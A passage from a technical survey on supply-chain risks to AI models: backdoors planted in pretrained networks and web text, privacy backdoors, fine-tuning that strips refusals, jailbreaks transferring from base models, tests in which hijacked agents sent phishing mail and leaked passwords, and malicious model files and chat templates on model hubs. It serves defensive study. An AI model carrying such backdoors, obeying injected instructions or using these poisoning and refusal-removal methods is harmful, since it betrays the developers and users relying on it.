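Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition*, attacked object detectors, which locate things in a picture. They trained an image network on ImageNet with 1,300 altered pictures, 0.1 percent of the total, so that it would recognize a small patch as a banana. Then they froze the network and trained only the detection layers on top. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, the patch made the detector report a nonexistent banana 99 percent of the time. Precision on normal pictures did not fall.

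Backdoors do not always carry over to a new kind of task. Seven older ones worked on more than 80 percent of marked pictures in the ImageNet classifier but less than 10 percent in the detector. Liu and colleagues' own attack also weakened in harder settings, succeeding 38 percent of the time with a network pretrained without labels and 10 to 12 percent of the time in software that locates cars in three dimensions. That software also became less precise on normal scenes, so a careful developer might have rejected the altered base model.

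Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor much more. The network has five stages, and the researchers unfroze the last one, two or three and trained them on clean downstream pictures. After six passes through the data, the backdoor's success rate fell from 88 percent to below 20. In their ethics statement, Liu and colleagues write that developers can remove the backdoor by fully fine-tuning the network on their own kind of images. The experiment is better evidence of a large reduction than of complete removal, because the first two stages stayed frozen throughout and the backdoor still sometimes worked.

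Wang, Liu and colleagues got the opposite result in *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (2024). They altered image networks of several designs and fine-tuned every layer for 20 passes on six classification tasks. For comparison, they did the same with two older attacks, BadEncoder and NeuBA. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the six tasks.

| Attack | ResNet-18 | VGG-11 | ViT-B/16 |
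|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 1–81% | 4–75% | below 1% |
| NeuBA | 3–14% | 49–64% | 56–82% |
| Wang and colleagues' attack | 99–100% | 91–100% | 99–100% |

Accuracy on normal pictures was usually within a percentage point of a clean model's, though it fell by about 3.5 points in two of the pet-recognition tests.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the downstream data. An ordinary trigger never appears there, so fine-tuning gradually breaks its link to the answer. Their method makes the network's internal features for a picture with the trigger resemble those for a picture from a real category, such as sunflowers. If the downstream task also includes sunflowers, fine-tuning keeps reinforcing the link between those features and the label "sunflower", which preserves the backdoor.

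The attacker must therefore guess a category that the product will have. A backdoor that targets sunflowers would do nothing predictable in a steel defect detector, but someone who published a network for surface inspection could reasonably guess "scratches". The success rates may also overstate the backdoor's contribution, because Wang and colleagues chose a trigger that already pushes the unaltered network towards the target category. The trigger is therefore partly an adversarial example and might fool some products built on the clean model too. The rates in the table do not separate this effect from the backdoor's.

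In the vision results, freezing the base model is the riskiest choice, but full fine-tuning protects against only some attacks. A developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't tell whether full fine-tuning will protect against it. Neither comparison includes adapters such as LoRA, which would probably preserve more of a backdoor than full fine-tuning does because they leave the base weights unchanged.

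### How little poisoned text a large language model needs

An attacker may not need to publish a model to plant a flaw, because makers of large language models train them on text from the public web, which outsiders can edit. Earlier work assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of that text, such as 0.1 percent, which becomes an impractical amount for a large model.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, which included the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave larger models proportionally more text. The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured it by the rise in perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is.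 They counted a rise of 50 as a success, and the successful attacks exceeded 200.

A backdoor planted with 250 altered documents worked in models of every size tested, although the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training text. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The researchers chose gibberish as the backdoor's output partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining. A more complicated behaviour might take more documents.

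The same pattern held when the researchers poisoned fine-tuning data. They trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. Results were similar when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's interface. A team that never handles weights can therefore add a backdoor to its own product if somebody has tampered with its training examples. A support assistant that learns from customers' messages is clearly at risk.

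The experiments provide less evidence about whether a backdoor from pretraining would reach a finished product. Souly and colleagues planted a different backdoor in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, so that a trigger switched its output from English to German. They then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The trigger's success rate fell slowly from nearly 100 percent, and the speed varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned text. They had only three such cases and did not draw a conclusion about what caused the variation.

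Before release, a maker also trains its model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive a realistic version of this training, and they call earlier findings inconclusive. According to their summary, Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish survived such training, but they trained their larger models on unrealistically little text. Hubinger and colleagues, also in 2024, found that backdoors survive more readily in large models, but they did not plant them during pretraining.

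If a backdoor survived the maker's own training, a downstream team's training would probably do little to remove it. The shop's support assistant needs only a short training run on an adapter, which should change the model far less than Souly and colleagues' extra pretraining did.

### Base models that leak their users' data

A planted flaw can also expose the data a downstream team uses for fine-tuning. If a hospital fine-tunes a language model on patients' notes, an outsider who can establish that one person's note was among them learns that the person was a patient there. Inferring that a record was in the training data is called membership inference. It works because a model usually predicts text it was trained on better than similar text outside its training data.

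Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, altered base models to make that difference larger for records the attacker already has. They fine-tuned the altered models on data that contained about half of these records and tried to identify which ones it included. The table shows the share of included records they recognised while allowing one false alarm per 100 records not in the data.

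| Base model and fine-tuning method | Unaltered base model | Altered base model |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model, all weights | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| Small language model, LoRA | 2.0% | 32.6% |
| Small language model, 8-bit QLoRA | 1.8% | 6.5% |
| Small language model, 4-bit QLoRA | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| CLIP, all weights | 18.8% | 50.3% |
| CLIP, last layer only | 2.4% | 32.4% |

Adapters gave real protection against this attack, particularly with 4-bit or 8-bit weights, though the fine-tuned model became slightly worse at predicting text. Full fine-tuning leaked the most, so the step that nearly removed Liu and colleagues' vision backdoor would make this attack more effective. No single way of fine-tuning is safest against every attack.

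The language results probably exaggerate the danger for a typical product, because each planted record appeared ten times in the fine-tuning data and models remember repeated text better. The attacker also needs the model's probabilities, not just its answers, though Wen and colleagues still recognised 45 percent of the records when they used only the five likeliest next words. In a test with invented patient records and a medical model, altering the model raised recognition from 2 percent to 93 percent. The alterations barely reduced the models' quality, so developers would have had no obvious reason to avoid them.

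In a separate study also called *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) recovered the training examples themselves. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the input that weight receives. They set up certain weights to change for one example and then stop changing, so the finished model contained a copy of that example. They recovered dozens of fine-tuning examples from an image network and BERT, including recognisable greyscale photographs and nearly complete questions.

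The strongest version of this attack needs the fine-tuned weights. A hospital that keeps its model on its own server would be safe from it, but a developer who publishes a fine-tuned model on a hub would also be publishing the stolen examples. With access only through an interface, the researchers could reconstruct a picture from a small, simple network using fewer than 10,000 queries. The attack also lowered accuracy and sometimes ruined the model. The researchers reported only the runs in which the model was not ruined, because a developer would presumably notice the failure and train again. They did not test LoRA.

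Some developers protect training data with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much any single example can affect the finished model. This puts a mathematical upper limit on leakage, and developers often accept a high limit because the actual leakage is usually much lower. In Feng and Tramèr's tests on small image networks, an altered base model raised the leakage nearly to the limit. A team that starts from a model it doesn't trust should therefore choose a limit that would be acceptable even if leakage reached it.

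### Detecting and removing backdoors

Two scanning programs caught an older backdoor but missed Liu and colleagues'. Neural Cleanse looks for a small pattern that would push every picture into one category, and treats a score above 2 as suspicious. It gave 1.64 to a clean network, 2.15 to one with the older backdoor and 1.93 to one with Liu and colleagues'. AEVA uses a threshold of 4 and gave −0.65, 4.57 and −0.65, in the same order. The test used only one network of each kind, so it gives little evidence of how often either program fails in general. Chen and colleagues argue that Neural Cleanse cannot find backdoors like their own, which cause errors without aiming at a particular answer.

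A developer can also check each input instead of the model. ONION, a filter for text, deletes words that make a sentence less fluent. It restored models attacked with BadPre to normal accuracy when each sentence contained one trigger word, but a small change in how the attackers inserted triggers defeated it in most cases. For pictures, Liu and colleagues tried TeCo, which checks how a picture's classification changes as its quality gets worse. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation of marked and normal pictures, TeCo scored 0.93 against an older backdoor and 0.76 against their own. It works only for classifiers, so it could not protect an object detector.

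Trying to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger can greatly reduce a network's accuracy, and few developers would accept that for a backdoor they only suspect. Wang and colleagues tried two methods on a network that recognised pet breeds with 88 percent accuracy and had a backdoor that worked almost every time. Resetting the last four layers to random values before fine-tuning cut the backdoor's success rate to 33 percent and accuracy to 79 percent. Switching off half of the channels, beginning with those that responded least to clean pictures, cut accuracy to 77 percent and left the backdoor's success rate at 90 percent.

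The researchers who reported these results were presenting attacks, and a paper about a new attack looks stronger if existing defences fail. They chose which defences to test and could adjust the attack to get past them, as Chen and colleagues did with ONION. A defender who had studied the new attack might do better. Still, a developer who scans a downloaded model today faces much the same situation as in these tests, because an attacker can try the public scanners before uploading the model.

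### Would a developer download the altered model?

Most of the experiments assume that the victim has already chosen the attacker's copy. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could lure people with a misleading web address. Liu and colleagues imagine a website that resembles the real one, but concede that the threat shrinks if users download official weights and verify them. Wen and colleagues recommend that makers publish checksums, like the hashes that DoorDash checks. A checksum or a signed file would expose a modified copy of a well-known model.

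Neither would help with a model that has no official version to compare it with. Hugging Face hosts many fine-tuned, merged and compressed models from individual uploaders. Shen and colleagues suggest that an attacker could attract users by offering a model for a specialised field such as medicine. But an unknown upload is unlikely to reach many products. The projects in the PeaTMOSS dataset used less than 1 percent of available models, so an attacker would have to become popular first or target a particular company.

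Poisoned web text would avoid this problem, because the backdoor would be in the official weights. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of the text that models take from Wikipedia, which is far more than 250 documents. They add that they have not shown a complete attack, from a web page to a released model. The poisoned text would have to get past the maker's data filters, and the backdoor would have to survive later training.

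Security researchers have found files on model hubs that attack a computer when loaded, but these files are not evidence that anyone has trained a backdoor into a model's weights.

The attacker must also get the trigger into the product. Anyone can type a phrase into a shop's support assistant, but making it produce gibberish in one's own chat achieves little. The risk is greater if the assistant reads other people's text, such as product reviews, where an attacker could hide the trigger and affect other customers' answers. A steel defect detector is harder to reach. Wang and colleagues' trigger changes every pixel slightly, so the attacker would need access to the image files, and could then simply replace a picture of a cracked part with one of a sound part. Anyone who can touch the steel before the camera photographs it could apply a printed patch like Liu and colleagues', such as a supplier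 who wants a bad batch accepted.

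## Experiments on safety training and on distillation

Planted flaws often survive fine-tuning, but a base model's good behaviour may not survive as reliably. In language models, the good behaviour most obviously at risk is refusing harmful requests. In a 2023 experiment, a version of Llama 2 complied with 0.3 percent of harmful requests before one pass through a harmless training set and 16 percent afterwards. Later work mostly agrees that refusals can weaken this way, although one study found hardly any loss. Weaknesses seem to last better, since prompts that got past a public base model's refusals worked more often on models fine-tuned from it than on unrelated ones.

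### What safety training adds, and how fine-tuning can remove it

After pretraining, a language model predicts likely text but has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help poisoning someone. Before release, its maker usually trains it further in two ways. In instruction tuning, the model learns from example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a refusal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and training pushes it towards the kind they prefer. Safety training is the part of this further training that teaches the model what to refuse.

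A developer who fine-tunes the released model starts from its weights $\theta$ and looks for a change $\Delta\theta$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\, \theta + \Delta\theta),$$

where $s_i$ is the developer's standing instruction in example $i$, $u_i$ the user's message, $a_i$ the desired answer, and $p$ the probability that the model gives to that answer. The sum covers only the developer's own examples. If none of them contains a harmful request, nothing in the formula penalises a change that weakens refusals.

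This alone doesn't explain why refusals should weaken, since Salman and colleagues' networks kept their fence feature because the downstream pictures contained no fences. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, suggest two explanations, catastrophic forgetting of the safety training and a conflict between being helpful and being harmless. Every example in an ordinary training set shows the model doing what the user asked, so the data tend to discourage refusing.

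### Harmless training data and harmful answers

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's interface. They also fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, a version of Meta's Llama 2 with safety training, on their own machines with Meta's official recipe. They trained both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of general instructions and answers. For Llama, they also used LLaVA-Instruct to connect the model to a CLIP image encoder.

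To measure safety, the researchers wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the share of answers with the worst rating, before and after one pass through the data.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
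| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

When Llama was trained on Alpaca, the number of worst-rated answers rose from one to 53. The starting rates differ between rows because the researchers used each dataset's own system prompt. They kept that prompt the same before and after training, so it can't explain the increase.

Refusals weakened most for requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning, in both models and with every dataset. Qi and colleagues suspect that the original safety training or the pretraining text covered some categories less thoroughly than others. A developer who checks a fine-tuned model with a few questions about bombs could therefore miss most of the weakening.

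Fine-tuning weakens safety training much more when that is the goal. Ten harmful examples, at a cost of under $0.20, raised the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses with the worst harmfulness rating from 1.8 to 88.8 percent. Ten examples with no harmful content, which taught the model to think of itself as absolutely obedient, raised it from 0 to 87.3 percent, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of them. A shop that fine-tunes a support assistant has no reason to do this on purpose, but its training conversations probably contain plenty of polite compliance, and the second result shows that a model can learn to stop refusing from data that look harmless.

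### Training choices that change the loss

Qi and colleagues also varied the settings for Llama and Alpaca. Larger training steps and smaller batches of examples per step generally led to more harmful answers, possibly because the weights moved further and less steadily. More passes through the data did not necessarily make the answers more harmful. The researchers think a model trained for too long on a narrow set of examples also becomes worse at answering harmful questions.

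Adding safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals, to the training data helped more. When the researchers mixed 250 of them into Alpaca, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers that received the worst rating fell from 31.8 to 21.8 percent. The share was 19.7 percent with 500 examples and 22.1 percent with 1,000, so the benefit levelled off early, and the model was still about four times as likely to give a worst-rated answer as before fine-tuning. When the training data contained 100 deliberately harmful examples, adding 100 safety examples reduced the share from 91.8 to 23.0 percent.

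The choice of harmless examples for fine-tuning also matters. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) summarises 2024 work by He and colleagues, who chose harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in the model's internal representations or in how they changed its weights. Fine-tuning on those examples degraded safety. A person reading the examples would probably not notice the resemblance, since it lies inside the model.

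Fine-tuning with adapters such as LoRA can still make a model less safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, substantially reduced the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than training on harmful data did. The paper's proposed method, which tries to preserve the model's internal geometry during fine-tuning, maintained refusals much better and stayed competitive at mathematics. In a harder test, with harmful training data and a different model, the protected model solved 63.5 percent of the mathematics problems, compared with 72.5 percent for the model trained with ordinary LoRA.

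Refusals may also be easier to restore than these losses suggest. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that steers harmful requests towards refusals. If that is right, fine-tuning disconnects the refusals rather than erasing them. The paper also cites earlier work in which the rise in unsafe answers sometimes levelled off after as few as 100 training examples, so even a small trial run could do most of the damage.

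### A study that found almost no loss

In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) also fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca for one pass, along with other models and datasets. They sent plain harmful requests to the models before and after fine-tuning. Almost none succeeded in either case, and they conclude that safety remained largely intact.

The training settings do not clearly explain the disagreement. Tan and colleagues used steps half as large as Qi and colleagues did, which should protect refusals, but batches of 16 examples instead of 128, which should weaken them. The difference in tests is a more likely reason. Tan and colleagues used requests from AdvBench, a public list of malicious instructions, and a different automatic judge. Qi and colleagues' 330 requests covered topics such as political campaigning, where refusals were among the first to disappear. A fine-tuned model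 may well keep refusing some kinds of harmful request, such as how to build a bomb, while complying with others, such as writing a fraudulent letter.

Together, the two results give developers a reason to test a model on a broad set of harmful requests both before and after fine-tuning. Such a test finds accidental losses of safety training but would miss a planted backdoor. Qi and colleagues built a model that gave worst-rated answers to 4.2 percent of the plain requests, but to 63.3 percent when three chosen words followed each one.

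### Prompts that work on the base model and the product

A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get past a model's refusals, and it may work even on a model that refuses every plain request. Attackers can test as many jailbreaks as they like on an open-weight model without any company seeing the attempts. Tan and colleagues measured how often prompts developed on a public base model also work on private models fine-tuned from it.

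In one study, researchers took eight public chat models with safety training, including versions of Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma. They fine-tuned each on five tasks in general instructions, programming and mathematics, and tested 100 harmful requests. They counted a prompt as transferring only if it worked on both the model they had developed it on and the fine-tuned target.

When an established automatic method developed attack prompts on a base model, the prompts worked on its fine-tuned versions 9.4 to 39.6 percent of the time, depending on the base. With full access to the fine-tuned model, the same method succeeded 29.6 to 70.2 percent of the time. An attacker who has only the public base therefore succeeds about a third to somewhat over half as often as one who has stolen the product's weights.

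To show that a flaw is inherited, an experiment must show that the shared origin makes a difference. In one comparison, attack prompts came from Llama-2-7b-Chat and a second chat model, Vicuna. They succeeded 40.2 percent of the time on models fine-tuned from Llama-2-7b-Chat, and between 0.6 and 21.8 percent of the time on models fine-tuned from seven other pretrained models. When the attacker had full access, four of those seven groups were easier to break than the Llama-2-7b-Chat group, so general weakness alone does not explain the higher rate. The lowest rate, 0.6 percent, was on models fine-tuned from Llama-2-13b-Chat, which has the same maker and a similar name but different weights.

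Tan and colleagues saw the same pattern across their other pairs of models, and cite earlier studies of image networks in which adversarial examples made for a base model often worked on its fine-tuned versions too. Their own, stronger attack succeeded 62.6 to 89.0 percent of the time and depended less on a shared origin. Its success rate often exceeded 60 percent on models from an unrelated base, and prompts developed on Qwen worked better on DeepSeek's descendants than on Qwen's own. The researchers had an interest in showing that their attack was strong. The effect of shared origin is more convincing because it appears clearly with an older method, whose success they had no reason to exaggerate.

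The downstream team's method of adapting the model made little difference to the stronger attack's success rate. The rate was 0 to 4 percentage points higher with LoRA than with full fine-tuning on the same data, and compressing the weights to 4 or 8 bits changed it by at most 6 points in either direction. Adding a round of reinforcement learning from human feedback after fine-tuning lowered the rate by 5 to 13 points, but more than half of the prompts still worked.

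These results give companies a reason not to name the base model of a product. An attacker who knows that a shop's assistant runs on gpt-oss-20b can practise on that model first. A company that doesn't disclose the base model, as Anysphere at first did not for Composer 2, denies attackers this help, but it also disadvantages its customers, who don't learn what the product is built on. Secrecy also protects less against attacks that work on unrelated models.

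### Government tests of open-weight models

If products inherit weaknesses from their base models, tests of those models should be useful to the companies that build on them. The best-known public tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, and cover base models rather than finished products.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4). With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also tested the models as agents, programs that carry out tasks with tools such as email, and hid malicious instructions where the agents would encounter them. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as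 likely to follow these instructions as those built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords.

The second result matters to a shop whose assistant reads customers' messages and can change orders. However, neither figure is the failure rate of any product. A company that builds on R1-0528 may lower the risk by adding filters, limiting what the agent can do, or requiring a person to approve its actions. It may also fine-tune the model, which could make it comply with some requests it now refuses.

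CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the set-up of a later test in more detail. GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers without adding safeguards, which is the default for a company that hosts the model itself. It warns that Z.ai's own service might give different results. For the security tests, CAISI used the American closed models as the public gets them, including any filters their makers add.

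The comparison therefore mixes what a model learned in training with what its maker has built around it. That is right for a company deciding between an American service and a downloaded Chinese model with nothing added, but it is weaker evidence of whose safety training is better. If the 2025 tests used a similar set-up, filters may explain part of the gap between 94 and 8 percent, though gpt-oss, one of the four American models, also has open weights.

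GLM-5.2 did better than its predecessors in some respects:

- None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it. It also withstood more rounds of new, automatically generated attacks than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the American closed ones.
- It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.
- It refused none of 10 tasks that asked it to develop working exploits (code that takes advantage of a security hole) without an openly malicious purpose.
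- It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test, and much more often than the American ones.

CAISI treats these refusal results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals. That matters for attackers who run the model themselves. An outsider typing into a shop's assistant can't change its weights, so for the shop the results are closer to a description of the model it would start with.

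A month after the weights of Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, came out in November 2025, CAISI published results showing that the model's censorship depended heavily on the language of the questions. The model agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and hardly any in Spanish or Arabic. A company that serves customers in Chinese but tests its assistant only in English would therefore get a misleadingly good result. CAISI did not report a jailbreak test for this model, or in its separate evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which looked at capability and cost (CAISI, 2026).

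The British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) joined CAISI for a preliminary test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, limited to cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders. The assessment was published on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the weights, so companies could read about the problem before building on the model.

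They may not get such warnings for newer models. The Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI, which has been renamed, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had been asking since August why its public reports had suddenly stopped.

iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests by the start-up Gray Swan. Within 15 attempts, hidden instructions compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 percent of the time and Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 percent of the time. Open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate. Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, says companies that host a model themselves need to know how well it behaves by default.

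### Traits that pass from teacher to student

Flaws can also spread through distillation, even if the student contains none of its teacher's weights. Work by Cloud and colleagues from 2025 suggests that deleting objectionable material from the teacher's output before training on it may not prevent this. They found that a student picked up a trait of its teacher from data that did not mention the trait, mainly when both came from the same base model. *Safety Offset Learning* cites their work as evidence that behavioural traits can pass through seemingly unrelated training data.

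The trait passes mainly between models that share a base model, so its transfer must depend on something in the weights they have in common. If the trait had been a subtle hint in the meaning of the text, any capable student model should have been able to learn it.

A short calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose teacher and student both start from base weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher's maker has changed them slightly, by $\delta$, which gave the teacher its trait. For some input, let the matrix $J$ describe how the model's outputs respond to small changes in the weights around $\theta_0$. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the square of that difference, its weights change by

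$$\Delta = \eta\, J^\top J\,\delta,$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. To see whether the student moves towards the teacher, multiply this change by the teacher's own:

$$\delta^\top \Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The result is never negative, so the step never moves the student against the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. If the teacher's outputs differ at all from those of the base model, the step moves the student partly in the same direction as that change. The argument fails for a student with unrelated weights, because the gap between its outputs and the teacher's then comes from all the differences between two separately trained networks, and closing that gap need not involve $\delta$.

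The calculation covers one small step in which the student is trained on the teacher's exact output probabilities. Real distillation takes many steps and often uses only the teacher's text, which carries less information. A step in the direction of $\delta$ also doesn't guarantee that the trait appears in the student's behaviour. So the calculation makes the finding plausible but doesn't predict how strong the effect will be in a given product.

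This pattern could arise in a common situation. A team that uses gpt-oss-20b for its support assistant and has too few training conversations might have another model write more. A version of gpt-oss-20b already fine-tuned for customer service would be a convenient choice, and teacher and student would then share a base model. If the teacher tended to favour one brand, the team could delete every sentence that named the brand and still pass on some of the preference. The assistant's lineage record would probably not mention the teacher.

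A teacher from a different base model would be safer, although the student can still learn any bias that appears openly in the teacher's text. But the calculation applies to useful changes as well as harmful ones. If a teacher with the same base had stronger refusals than the student, ordinary customer conversations that it wrote might slightly strengthen the student's refusals, whereas the same conversations written by people would tend to weaken them.

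## Scans of model hubs and reports of malicious models

Scans of model hubs give some idea of what attackers actually do, whereas the experiments on planted flaws show what they could do to a downloaded model. The scans mostly find files that can run code on the computer of anyone who loads them, a cruder threat than a backdoor in the weights. A study from October 2026 took 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security scanner had flagged and found 3,757 of them named in public code. A month later, a search of all 3.27 million public model repositories on the hub reported only five malicious models. The counts do not conflict, because the study included any file that could be dangerous, while the search counted only actual attacks of one kind.

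### What loading software trusts

A model on a hub comes with more than its weights, and the software that loads it acts on some of this other content, which can harm a computer. Reading the weights alone cannot, because they are only numbers.

The best-known case is pickle, a format for saving almost any Python object. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and the loading program carries them out even if they call a function that has nothing to do with the model. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* notes that PyTorch saves weights in this format by default, and that the hub lists the functions each pickle file imports so that developers can look for odd ones. PyTorch has blocked unexpected functions by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025, but many computers still have older versions, and developers can switch the protection off. In September 2025, *Fickling's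 new AI/ML pickle file scanner*, from the security company Trail of Bits, still described pickle as a pervasive security problem.

Some formats save the network's design together with its weights. The design can include functions that the model's maker wrote, and these may run each time the model processes an input. The security company Protect AI's scanner looks for such functions in Keras and TensorFlow files.

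Other models need Python code that their makers publish in separate files beside the weights. Hugging Face's loading libraries should refuse to run this code unless the developer sets an option called `trust_remote_code`. A developer who reads the code before agreeing to run it is fairly safe, but only with the version she read. If her program always fetches the newest version, it will also run any code the maker adds later, without asking her again.

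Language models usually also come with a chat template, a short program that puts each conversation into the model's message format. Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that GGUF, a common format for running language models on one's own computer, stores the template inside the model file. Other formats keep it in a separate file.

Many programs run the template in a restricted environment with no access to the operating system. But the template still controls all the text the model reads, so it can add instructions that never appear in the chat window. In the shop's support assistant, an instruction added as if it came from the developer would outrank anything the customer writes. If the model can also run commands or change orders, that instruction may do as much damage as malicious code.

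### Flagged models in public code

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, asked whether developers use models that scanners have flagged. They took the flagged models from Insights DB, Protect AI's public database of Hugging Face scans, which listed 16,977 of them in January 2026. The warnings cover code that runs when somebody loads the file, unsafe operations that run when the model processes an input, and hidden changes to the network's design that respond to a trigger. They do not cover backdoors trained into the weights.

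The three researchers searched GitHub for each model's exact name. They also used Hugging Face's base-model tags to find models fine-tuned from the flagged ones, and searched the code of applications on Spaces, Hugging Face's hosting service for applications built on models.

| Where the flagged models turned up | Flagged models involved | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
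| Repositories that publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
| Base models for fine-tuning | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models, 43 of them also flagged |
| Applications on Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

The 22 percent is not directly comparable with the PeaTMOSS data, in which projects loaded fewer than one percent of the models on the hubs. PeaTMOSS counted only confirmed loading commands, whereas a search for a model's name also finds it in tests and in files that only list models. When Nguyen and colleagues kept only Python files that were not tests, 1,156 files remained in 817 repositories, about 16 percent of the 5,040.

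The most frequently named model on the list, with 976 mentions in 350 repositories, is `hf-internal-testing/tiny-random-OnnxStableDiffusionPipeline`, which Hugging Face made for automated software testing. As its name indicates, it is tiny and its weights are random, so nobody would build a product on it.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that a mention does not prove that a program ever loads the model, let alone that anyone exploited it. But they also missed model names that a program builds while running, as well as models from other hubs, and they consider their totals a lower bound. That is plausible for the number of projects that name a flagged model, but much less certain for the number in danger.

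### Do derived models inherit the flag?

Of the 419 models fine-tuned from flagged ones, 43 (about 10 percent) were also flagged, compared with less than one percent of all models on Hugging Face. Fine-tuned models might therefore seem to inherit the danger from the models they are based on.

However, these warnings seem to be inherited only rarely. Of the 16,977 flagged models, 3,765 name a base model, and only 57 of those have a base that is also flagged. So in more than 98 percent of the cases that can be traced, the warning is new in the derived model, probably because of the way its maker saved or packaged the files.

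Malicious instructions in a pickle file are separate from the model's weights. When a developer loads the weights, fine-tunes them and saves the result, the software writes a new file from the numbers in memory, normally without the instructions. By then, however, the instructions have already run on the developer's computer. A malicious chat template is more likely to survive, because developers often save the template unchanged with the fine-tuned model.

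The study's main example is `lxyuan/distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments-student`, a classifier that judges whether a text is positive or negative. Protect AI flagged it because loading its pickle file could run code. It has more than 655,000 downloads, and its name appears 594 times in 449 repositories, more than that of any other flagged model not made for testing. It also appears in 82 applications on Spaces.

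Five repositories that use the classifier publish container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. One belongs to Activepieces, a tool for automating office work, and its plugin for connecting to Hugging Face contains the classifier's name. The plugin is written in TypeScript, whereas pickle is a Python format, so the program may send text to Hugging Face's servers without opening the weight file itself. In that case the danger would be to those servers rather than to the computers of people who run Activepieces.

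Developers have fine-tuned the classifier into 24 other models with 11,925 downloads between them, more than half of the downloads of all 419 derived models. Four of the 24 use Safetensors, a format that holds no executable code. The other 20 kept the older format, which can carry harmful code. Nobody had scanned most of the 24, though several showed warnings about the functions their pickle files import. Nguyen and colleagues think the original weakness may have spread to these models. Their evidence shows that the risky format spread, but not that any of the models contain harmful code. They write that Hugging Face's scanner had confirmed the original classifier as malicious, but they describe no harmful code in it.

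### Checks missing from the code

Nguyen and colleagues also examined what the 817 repositories do with a flagged model's name. They turned each file into a graph of how data moves through the program and replaced the names with a single marker. They then used a second tool to find the 50 most frequent structures around that marker for each software library. They removed structures contained in larger ones, which left 195 patterns.

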